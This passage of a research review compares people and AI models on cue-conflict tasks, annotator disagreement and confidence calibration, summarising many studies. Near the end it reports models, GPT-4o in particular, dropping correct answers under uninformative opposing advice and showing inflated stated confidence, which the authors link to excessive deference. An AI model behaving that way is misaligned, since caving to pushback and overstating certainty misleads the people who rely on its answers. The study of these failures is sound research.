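Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses 6,000 pictures that each show a clear shape or a clear texture. The score for each picture is 1 divided by the right label's rank among all the network's labels, so second place earns 1/2. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score for shape and texture, whereas the old images had given a texture preference of 0.77. But the new pictures show one cue at a time, and the shapes and textures come from different categories, such as hourglasses and strawberries. The 0.49 means that the network recognises these textures about as well as these shapes, but it doesn't show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted.

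Despite these criticisms, the original result still shows that people and CNNs gave very different answers to the same images. But it no longer supports the claim that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture, and a shape bias of 22% can't be used to measure how much a network relies on texture.

### Where vision-language models stand

Vision-language models fall between the two groups on the original images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found shape biases of 53% to 74% when models chose from a list of categories. Changing the prompt could lower the score to 49% or raise it to 72%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in networks trained with guidance from text, so learning from language may favour shape.

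The best comparison between newer models and people uses other cues. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built seven kinds of conflict from photographs of 16 types of object and collected ten human answers for every image. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose the first cue named in each row, counting only answers that matched one of the two cues.

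| Conflict | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, against a word written over it | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Coarse structure, against fine detail from another photograph | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Foreground, against background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Left picture, against right picture | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
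| Top picture, against bottom picture | 50.5% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% |

In the other two conflicts, which mix colour channels or mathematical components of the photographs, the models' answers tended to follow the same cue as people's. People's preference for coarse structure depends partly on viewing conditions, because fine detail is harder to see on a small or distant screen.

Model size had a consistent effect only on the conflict between object and word. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of object answers rose from 29.4% in the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 96.5% in the largest (27 billion). Small models therefore followed the word more often than people did and large models less often, so a mid-sized model could match the human figure simply because of its size.

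Gavrikov and colleagues also measured how evenly a model divided its probability between the cues in each image. With two cues, their score is twice the smaller share, so a 90–10 split scores 0.2 and an even split scores 1. When objects conflicted with words, InternVL3.5-8B averaged 0.33 and Gemma-4-12B averaged 0.04, which means they gave the less likely cue an average of about 17% and 2% of the probability. InternVL chose the object and the word almost equally often across the whole set, largely because it firmly favoured the object in some images and the word in others.

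Some of the conflicting information may already be hard to recover before the language model processes the image. In the four models tested, prompts that asked specifically for the object or the word succeeded at least 96% of the time, while those that asked for coarse structure or fine detail succeeded at most 68% of the time. Linear probes identified both objects in left–right and top–bottom conflicts with 96% to 99% accuracy, but reached at most 72% for coarse structure and fine detail.

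### The Stroop task in text

In the Stroop task, which the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop described in 1935, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. A participant who sees RED in blue ink must say "blue". People respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the word and ink disagree than when they agree. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), children who can't yet read show little of this interference, and it grows as reading becomes automatic. The review's explanation is that people are more practised at reading than at naming colours, so they read the word before they can name the colour.

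In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with data from earlier human studies. The models came from 23 families and had between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. In the text version of the Stroop task, a written colour label replaces the ink colour, and the model must report the label and ignore the word.

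On average, the models tested by Hou and colleagues were right 92.6% of the time, and people 97.6%, when word and colour agreed. When the two conflicted, accuracy fell to 55.5% for models and 92.5% for people. Models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time, and people 4.2% of the time. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), an image benchmark, separates interference from general trouble with colours by measuring the share of errors that name the word. In Hou and colleagues' results, that share is about 84% for models and 56% for people, so most of the models' errors came from the distracting word.

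The next table gives results for the Stroop task and five others. In the flanker task, the participant reports the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows. In the 2-back task, the participant says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. In go/no-go, the participant responds to one colour but not another. All figures are percentages or differences in percentage points.

| Task and measure | People | All 54 models | Nine models with at least 27 billion parameters |
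|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors under conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors under conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| 2-back: ordinary letters wrongly called a match | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
| Go/no-go: responses to the wrong colour | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |
| Digit span: extra errors when repeating digits backwards | 4.7 | 41.9 | 19.8 |
| False belief: right answers about a character's mistaken belief | 98.3 | 77.2 | 90.5 |

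Only three of the nine larger models lost more accuracy to Stroop conflict than people did, and with so few models the average excess of 4 points is uncertain. Size did not help on every task, as the 2-back result shows. The modest flanker average understates the effect of conflict, because many models answered poorly even when all the arrows agreed and so had little accuracy to lose. Among the 18 models that were clearly above chance on those easy items, conflict raised the error rate by 32 points more than it did for people.

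The text versions change the tasks as well as the participants. In the original Stroop task, reading competes with colour naming, which people practise less. In text, the model reads both the word and the colour, so this difference disappears. The human participants also worked under time pressure. Much of the human effect is a delay, which the text version can't measure. A model that answers directly can't slow down on a hard item, although some models can write out reasoning first. In the memory tasks, the letters and digits stay visible to the model.

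Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions. People with unlimited time might make almost no errors, in which case the true gap would be wider than the reported one. The Stroop result still shows that many models, when told which of two conflicting labels to report, often report the other. It also allows a fair comparison between models, since all received the same text.

### Confidence ratings and constant bets

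Two of the 13 tasks measure confidence. In the first, models answered two-choice questions in French and rated their confidence in each answer. They were right 65.9% of the time with an average confidence of 85.9%, while people were right 72.2% of the time with an average confidence of 79.3%. But only 21 of the 54 models were both less accurate and more confident than people.

The models' stated confidence also separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did, with a type-2 AUROC of 0.573 compared with 0.714. Forty-seven models scored below the human average. Lower accuracy can reduce this measure, but the gap was still 0.11 among the 30 models that were clearly above chance. In the nine larger models, the gap was 0.03, with a wide margin of error.

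The models' token probabilities often contained information about correctness that was missing from their stated confidence. Hou and colleagues reran 51 models and recorded the probability of each answer option. In the 41 models for which they could do this on at least half the questions, these probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.763, slightly above the score for people's confidence ratings, while the same models' stated confidence scored 0.569.

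In the second task, participants decided whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and bet one or two sweets on each decision. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always made the same bet, 29 of them the low one. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly and never bet high. In a follow-up, the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for, and only seven consistently followed the amount. This suggests that the constant bets mostly reflect a preference for a label rather than an inability to tell when an answer was right. There is no human figure to compare them with.

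### Coloured words in images

Image versions of the Stroop task restore the conflict between reading and seeing. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, printed ten colour words in ten colours each and asked six models, "What color is the word in this image?" They chose this wording because it is ambiguous and can refer to either the ink or the colour the word names, but they scored the ink as the right answer.

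On the 90 conflicting images, most models named the word more often than the ink colour. Kosmos-2 never gave the ink colour, while LLaVA gave it 54.4% of the time. BLIP-2 mentioned both in 31.1% of its answers, for example by saying that the word BLUE was written in red. This is arguably the best response to an ambiguous question, because the user learns about the conflict.

Clearer questions changed the results. Across nine wordings that asked about the ink or the letters, Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink between 24% and 97% of the time. The most successful wording asked for "the color of the letters in this picture". With a longer instruction to ignore the written word, the model named the ink only 31.1% of the time. The same model could therefore look far worse than people or about as good, depending on the wording. All six models are also several generations old.

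The researchers investigated why CLIP, which chooses the caption that best fits an image, made these errors. It picked the right ink colour for only 20% of the conflicting words but about 78% of scrambled nonsense words, so poor colour recognition explains only part of its failure. When they printed the invented word "zarp" in each colour and added it to the list of possible colours, CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It was matching letters in the image to letters in the caption, which requires no knowledge that a word names a colour.

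### Why a similar effect may have a different cause

Almost any system that sometimes uses the wrong cue will make more errors when the cues conflict. A program that names the ink colour on a random 90% of trials and reads the word on the rest would score 100% when word and ink agree, because either cue gives the right answer, and 90% when they conflict. Its accuracy would fall by about as much as people's does, although it has no practised skill to suppress.

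More detailed comparisons can expose such differences. In the 2-back task, both people and models are more likely to report a match for lures, letters that repeat a recent one at the wrong distance, than for other non-matching letters. But people reported a match 36.7 percentage points more often for real matches than for lures, while the difference for models was only 4.8 points. Most models could barely do the task, so their errors on lures do not show that they were confused in the same way as people.

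Conflict adaptation is a more demanding test. People usually handle a Stroop conflict better if the previous trial was also a conflict, and an influential theory is that detecting one conflict makes the brain exert more control on the next. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, showed 13 models images with two coloured words and asked for both ink colours in order. In 12 models, the correct second colour had a higher log probability when the first word had also been a conflict. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered every item correctly, so it had little room to improve. Simple repetition can't explain the effect, because the two words never shared a colour.

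Hu points out that the first conflict may instead clarify the task. If the first word is RED in red ink, "red" is the right answer whether the model is reading words or naming colours. If it is RED in blue ink, the correct answer "blue" shows that the task is to name colours, and that answer is in the context when the model produces its second answer. A model could therefore improve by continuing the pattern, without detecting any conflict.

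To look for a mechanism, Hu disabled a group of features inside InternVL 3.5 4B that were more active after a first conflict. When the second word conflicted with its ink, the error rate rose from 2.5% to 20.8% if the first word had also conflicted, and from 17.5% to 59.2% if the first word had matched. Performance barely changed when the second word matched its ink, which suggests that the features help specifically with conflicts. However, a model that had lost some of its ability to name colours could still get those matching items right by reading the word. Repeating the test with plain patches of colour would show whether that ability was intact.

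## Cases on which people disagree: the spread of human and model judgements

Annotators can give the same text different but plausible labels because the text is ambiguous, the labelling rules are unclear or their values differ. This is called human label variation. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite research that attributes most disagreement to systematic causes like these rather than carelessness. A content moderator who sees only the majority label can't tell which cases are contested and need a second opinion.

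### Measuring spread and distance

Suppose five people rate how likely a statement is on a scale from 0 to 100, and answer 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. If a researcher groups the ratings into low (below 34), middle (34 to 66) and high (above 66), the groups' shares are 20%, 60% and 20%. The entropy of these shares is

H = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + p_2 log₂ p_2 + p_3 log₂ p_3) = 1.37 bits.

The entropy would be 0 if all five ratings fell into one group, and its maximum for three groups is 1.58 bits. Entropy differs from variance. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100 have six times the variance of the first set but an entropy of only 0.97 bits, because they form two tight clusters. Differential entropy is the equivalent measure for a continuous scale without groups, and it can be negative when the ratings nearly coincide.

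The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move to match those in another. With five ratings in each set, it is the average difference between the two sets when both are sorted and paired in order. Suppose the human ratings are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, and a model answers the same question five times with 80, 80, 85, 85 and 90. The differences are 60, 40, 35, 25 and 10, so the distance is 34. A model that answered 50 every time would match the human median, but the distance would still be 16 because its answers have no spread.

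### Likelihood ratings from people and reasoning models

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare people with reasoning models. They gave both groups 210 items, each describing a situation and a possible effect, and asked how likely the effect was. One item pairs a drought in a region with crops perishing, and another pairs the same drought with contaminated water. Neither effect is certain or impossible, so there is no answer key.

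Each item had 25 to 30 human ratings after inattentive participants were excluded. The ratings for an item almost always clustered around one value rather than splitting into separate groups. People agreed most about effects they found very likely or very unlikely, and they never closely agreed that an effect was moderately likely. They took somewhat longer on items they disagreed about, which suggests that the disagreement came more from difficulty than from inattention.

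The researchers had 30 new participants rate 30 of the same items to find out how closely one group of people matches another. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, and the distributions of their ratings did not differ significantly. A third group, which saw slightly different wording, gave almost the same result.

Eight reasoning models released in 2025, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then each rated every item 30 times. Their ratings resembled people's for effects that people considered nearly certain or nearly impossible. They matched people's ratings much less well on the other items, because the models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. GPT-5 did so more often than the rest. The second group of people's ratings matched the first group's about equally well across the whole scale. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than people's on all 210 items,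 and the other models' ratings almost never varied more than people's.

The models' written reasoning reflected some of the uncertainty. In 90 of 100 reasoning texts the researchers read, the model considered alternatives, such as whether the owner of a bicycle with a flat tyre might replace the tube instead of pumping it up. Most models also wrote more about items that divided people, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. But the final ratings reflected little of this uncertainty, and raising the reasoning-effort setting did not significantly change the median rating of any item tested.

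Models also differ from people when they choose labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* compares the probabilities that vision-language models give to "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" with the share of people who chose each label. The two matched less closely when a statement referred to a picture than when it referred to a text, even for items that most people labelled neutral.

### Texts that divide both coders and models

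People and models may still find the same items difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, using 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and three human coders answered the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning.

For each text, the researchers set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with more reliable human coding, models agreed with the coder set aside about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% when they didn't. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

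When two of the three coders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with one of them, so the coder set aside is always in the majority. The 66% therefore means that the models agreed with the human majority on about two-thirds of the divided texts. Coin flips would be expected to match it on half.

The models also disagreed with one another more on these texts. If a share p of the models answers "yes", the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ is 2p(1 − p). In the studies with more reliable coding, this chance averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. A vote of 11 models to 2 would give a value close to the second figure.

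Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. Their evidence is chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the more reliable studies, agreement averaged 0.61 between the human coders, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between the human coders and each model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. Nakamura and colleagues did the human coding themselves, without training for the tasks or discussing difficult texts, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard.

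This result is compatible with the narrow spread that Kamath and colleagues found, because they measured variation within each model and this study measured variation between models. One model can give the same label every time it reads an ambiguous text, while another consistently gives the opposite label.

Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. For a task about references to an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several models and the coders reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A majority vote on the original labels would have hidden the fixable problem with the instructions.

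### Opposite verdicts from equally accurate models

Models can also disagree about statements that seem obvious to people. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model 40 times to detect toxic text. They changed only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published classifier, or better.

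At least two of these versions gave opposite verdicts on 34% of the test texts. In a second set of 16 classifiers, the figure was 24%. Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin, since the seed has nothing to do with the content of a post. However, a text counts toward the 34% even if only one of the 35 classifiers differs from the rest. Two classifiers from the first set disagreed on only 8.3% of texts on average, and the typical split on contested texts was about 30 to 5.

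The classifiers conflicted more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also conflicted on many texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Ambiguity in the texts therefore can't explain all of the conflicts. Poor classifier accuracy may be part of the explanation, since the published classifier was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of the four main datasets.

Newer studies modify this finding but don't overturn it. Nakamura and colleagues used larger, general-purpose models and confirmed that disagreement is concentrated on texts that divide people. But even when their three coders were unanimous, two models would still have disagreed about 8% of the time. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of them as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%,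 so the choice of model can still determine whether a post stays online. Neither study retrained a modern model with different seeds, so it is unclear how much of the original effect persists.

### Predicting how people will split

A model that gives only one label could still be useful if it could predict when people would disagree. Ni and colleagues asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate the percentage of annotators who would choose a given label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. The researchers compared ordinary chat models, the same models told to reason step by step, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers.

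The table shows the average error, in percentage points, across all model sizes and five datasets. It covers items where between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority.

| Prompt | Chat models, direct answer | Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 26 | 21 | 25 |
| With five examples | 24 | 24 | 26 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models, though the benefit almost disappeared when the prompt included examples. Reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, and rarely improved when made to reason for longer.

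None of these errors is small, given that a program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 points on these items, where the true percentage was always between 33% and 67%. Such a program would do badly on items that people agree about, but the comparison suggests that models often predict a clear majority where there is none. On a random sample of ordinary items, reasoning models had no consistent advantage or disadvantage. Small models trained on thousands of human labels often did better than any of the prompted models.

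Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, made different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1's reasoning was mostly about the labelling guidelines, on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and programming, where most problems have one right answer, causes this difference, but the sample is too small to establish that.

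In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' emotion labels vary most on the texts that divide people most, using 640,000 responses from four models to two datasets. On Reddit comments with 28 possible emotion labels, the correlation between the entropy of the human labels and that of the model's labels was only 0.20 to 0.24. Each comment had just three to five annotators, so the human entropy is imprecise, which limits how high the correlation can be. But a small model fine-tuned on other comments from the same dataset reached 0.47, so this imprecision doesn't fully explain the low scores.

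The models matched people best on emotions signalled by obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as realisation. An overall score could hide such weaknesses. Qwen3-8B came closest to the human distributions on average, but Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to cautious predictions that avoided large errors.

### How question design changes the labels

Reiter and colleagues tested whether the setup of a labelling task affects the result. They asked about offensive language and hate speech together in either order, or separately. They showed tweets one at a time or in groups of six, with or without asking for a confidence rating. Seven models each labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 designs.

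The models' labels were very stable when the design stayed the same, with a median chance-corrected agreement of 0.91, but agreement fell to 0.76 between designs. Repeating one prompt many times therefore makes labels look more dependable than they are.

Question design affects people's answers too. Earlier research collected human labels for the same tweets under five designs. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets across designs. It leaves out the model designs that asked for confidence, because none of the human versions asked for it.

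| Label | People | Models | Models relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 times |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 times |

The comparison is approximate because people and models did not receive identical sets of designs. The same change could have opposite effects. When people and models were asked about both categories together, the share of tweets they called offensive fell by 6.0 points for people but rose by 2.7 points for models. Showing tweets in groups raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four. Researchers therefore can't use a pilot study with people to predict how a particular model will respond to a design.

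Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of the instructions constant, but wording can matter even more. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) describes a task in which models classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across prompts with equivalent meanings. Kamath and colleagues found that a small change in wording barely affected people's ratings, but they tested only one change, on a different task.

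### Whether one model can stand in for a population

A critic could object that 30 answers from one model are not comparable with answers from 30 people. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages.

Suppose one person's repeated ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 5, and different people's average ratings of it have a standard deviation of 20. The total variance is 5² + 20² = 425, of which only 25 comes from variation within a person. Sampling one model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking many people once, so even a perfectly humanlike model would show much less spread than a group. Kamath and colleagues collected one rating per person for each item, so we can't separate the two sources of variation in their data.

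The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain why the models avoided the middle of the scale. Many individual people gave ratings near the middle, so a model that behaved like any one of them should sometimes do the same. Whatever its cause, the lack of spread also matters when a researcher replaces a group of annotators with repeated answers from one model.

Raising the temperature adds variety, but in Kamath and colleagues' tests some models began to produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. Assigning a different persona to each answer, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa, had little effect on the spread.

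Judging items from different perspectives may still help identify the contentious ones. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had GPT-5.4 nano judge 1,000 online comments from five viewpoints, including protection from harm and freedom of expression. Disagreement among the five verdicts had a correlation of 0.34 with human disagreement, compared with 0.31 for ten repeated answers from a single viewpoint. The correlation rose to 0.41 when the measure also included how similar the five written justifications were. Even this combined measure accounts for only about 17% of the variation in human disagreement, so it is better suited to choosing comments for human review than to replacing the reviewers.

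Asking a model to estimate the percentages directly avoids the objection, because a single answer can describe a whole population. Ni and colleagues found that on divisive items, these estimates were closer to the human percentages than estimates from repeated sampling in 98% of comparisons. But the sampling method was at a disadvantage because its prompt asked for the most likely human label, which favours the majority answer.

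Another option is to combine several models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, finds that scores from three models varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one model. Combining all eight models in Kamath and colleagues' study brought the ratings closer to people's, though the ratings from a second group of people were closer still.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how far this approach can go. Suppose that 60% of people choose one label and 40% another. If a researcher estimates these shares from m randomly chosen people, the expected squared error, added over both labels, is

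(1 − 0.6² − 0.4²) / m = 0.48 / m.

A group of models with an error of 0.16 would therefore be equivalent to three people. On three language tasks, 32 models together were equivalent to only 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. The models tended to make the same errors, which averaging does not remove. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

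## Stated confidence and changes of mind under contradiction

For questions with discrete answers, conflicting evidence should lower an answerer's confidence, and stronger contradictory evidence should change it more. Few experiments give people and models the same conflicting evidence, so the closest comparisons of their confidence come from ordinary difficult questions.

### People and chatbots rating their own answers

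*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 1,000 people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tasks were to predict American football results and Oscar winners, identify quick sketches, and answer two sets of trivia questions, one about an unnamed university. For the sketches and trivia, participants predicted their score beforehand and estimated it again afterwards. The table shows average numbers of answers.

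| Task | Answerer | Correct | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 general trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 general trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 general trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
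| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| 30 university questions | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| 30 university questions | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |

Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. ChatGPT did as well as people, but its estimate became less accurate after the task, while people's became more accurate. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard an answer was to find and that chatbots lack this cue. The general trivia results fit this explanation less well, because people's final estimates of their own scores were below chance and Claude Haiku's estimates improved with experience on both sets of trivia.

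Across all five tasks, the models' estimates of their own scores were closer to the truth than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, about as close in four and further away in seven. The models' confidence in individual answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's did in 10 of 28 comparisons, equally well in 14 and worse in four. The 100 runs of one chatbot are weaker evidence than answers from 100 different people.

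Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, found a clearer difference with an older model, GPT-4. They asked GPT-4 and 87 people general-knowledge questions about Japan with two answer options, four options or none. Without options, people's accuracy fell from 73% to 52% and their average confidence from about 71% to 56%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 88% to 78%, but its confidence fell only from about 96% to 93%.

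### Confidence when every option is wrong

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become less confident when something is missing from a medical question. They used 500 multiple-choice questions and first added warnings, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. Average stated confidence fell by at most 4 percentage points, and by only 1 point for GPT-5. The warnings removed no information and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence need not have fallen, although the researchers treat the small falls as a failure to register uncertainty.

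They then removed the right option from each question and replaced it with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Confidence, original question | Confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 69.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.3% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 87.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
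| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 99.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 97.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |

High confidence means about 80% or more. GPT-5 abstained less often than Mistral 7B, but Mistral made four times as many high-confidence errors. The figures for Llama are slightly inconsistent, because the paper elsewhere gives the model's total error rate as 79.8%.

The questions still contained all their clinical details, so a knowledgeable doctor would conclude that the right answer was missing from the list. The experiment shows how confident models are when every diagnosis or treatment on offer is wrong, but not how they respond to an incomplete patient record. The researchers did not test doctors for comparison.

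### Why the method of asking matters

With the right option removed, Llama reported an average confidence of 97% but gave its chosen option an average token probability of only 28%, close to an even split between four options. GPT-4o's two averages were similar, at 86% and 88%.

Stated confidence and token probability can diverge partly because models use few values when they state their confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites evidence that more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. It also cautions that token probability partly measures how fluent an answer is. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

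That may be one reason why token probabilities often separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does, as Hou and colleagues found across a set of psychological tasks. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found something similar for medical questions and advised clinicians and patients not to rely on a chatbot's own rating of its certainty.

However, token probability depends on the text before the answer. A model might give "Oslo" a probability of 55% directly after a question, but 99% after writing a paragraph of reasoning that concludes in favour of Oslo, because it is then repeating its own conclusion. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong the same, and varied only how they measured the scores. An earlier version of the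 paper, *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026), lists the choices that researchers often leave unstated: which version of the answer to score, how to combine its tokens, and what text to place before it. Without those details, a claim that one kind of confidence is better calibrated is hard to interpret.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked models how confident they were about questions before asking separately for the answers, which significantly reduced overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the model's answer as the user's, which improved calibration by up to 26%. Part of a model's confidence seems to come from being shown that it has already given an answer.

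### Opposing advice and the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both this effect and the response to contradiction. They gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. They took its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy.

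The researchers then asked each question again and added advice from a fictitious second model. They varied its stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and its advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half of the conditions, Gemma could see its first answer, and in the rest the researchers replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a person's first answer in this way, because people remember what they chose.

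If p is the confidence in the first answer and r is the accuracy of an adviser who opposes it, an ideal observer's new confidence is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

With p = 80% and r = 70%, the formula gives 0.24/0.38, or 63%, so the ideal observer becomes less sure but keeps the answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. In this example, a shift that large would take Gemma's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

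The formula also implies that an observer should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence, but Gemma switched far more readily than that.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually abandoned an answer it had held with 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though such advice provides no information on a two-option question.

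Seeing its first answer had the opposite effect. With that answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence averaged 21 points above the ideal even though it had received no new information. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, Gemma corrected it 74.5% of the time. The effect also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, but that prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which gave Gemma a reason to ignore the answer.

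The next table shows how far each model's confidence in its first answer was above (+) or below (−) the ideal, in percentage points.

| Model | First answer visible, no advice | First answer hidden, opposing advice | First answer visible, opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +14 | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | +14 | −31 | −25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfect in the last column only because its tendency to keep its first answer and its overreaction to criticism nearly cancelled out. In GPT-4o, the overreaction was stronger, and the model changed its answer 84% of the time when given opposing advice.

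Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. But they point out that deference alone should make models overweight agreement as well, and would not explain why models change their answers less often when they can see their first answer. Their formula treats the adviser's errors as independent, although the prompt described the adviser as having learned from the same data. Shared data would mean that agreement deserved even less weight than the formula gives it.

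People also become attached to their choices. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants decided which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. The participants' estimates were strongly biased towards the side they had already chosen.

But psychologists usually find that people give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion, whereas Gemma gave it too much when its first answer was hidden. It is fairer to compare people with models that can see their first answer, and in that condition the two versions of Gemma are closer to people than GPT-4o is. People also don't discount all advice equally. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants relied too much on advisers who were generally overconfident, and too little on changes in an adviser's confidence that predicted when the advice was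 right.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

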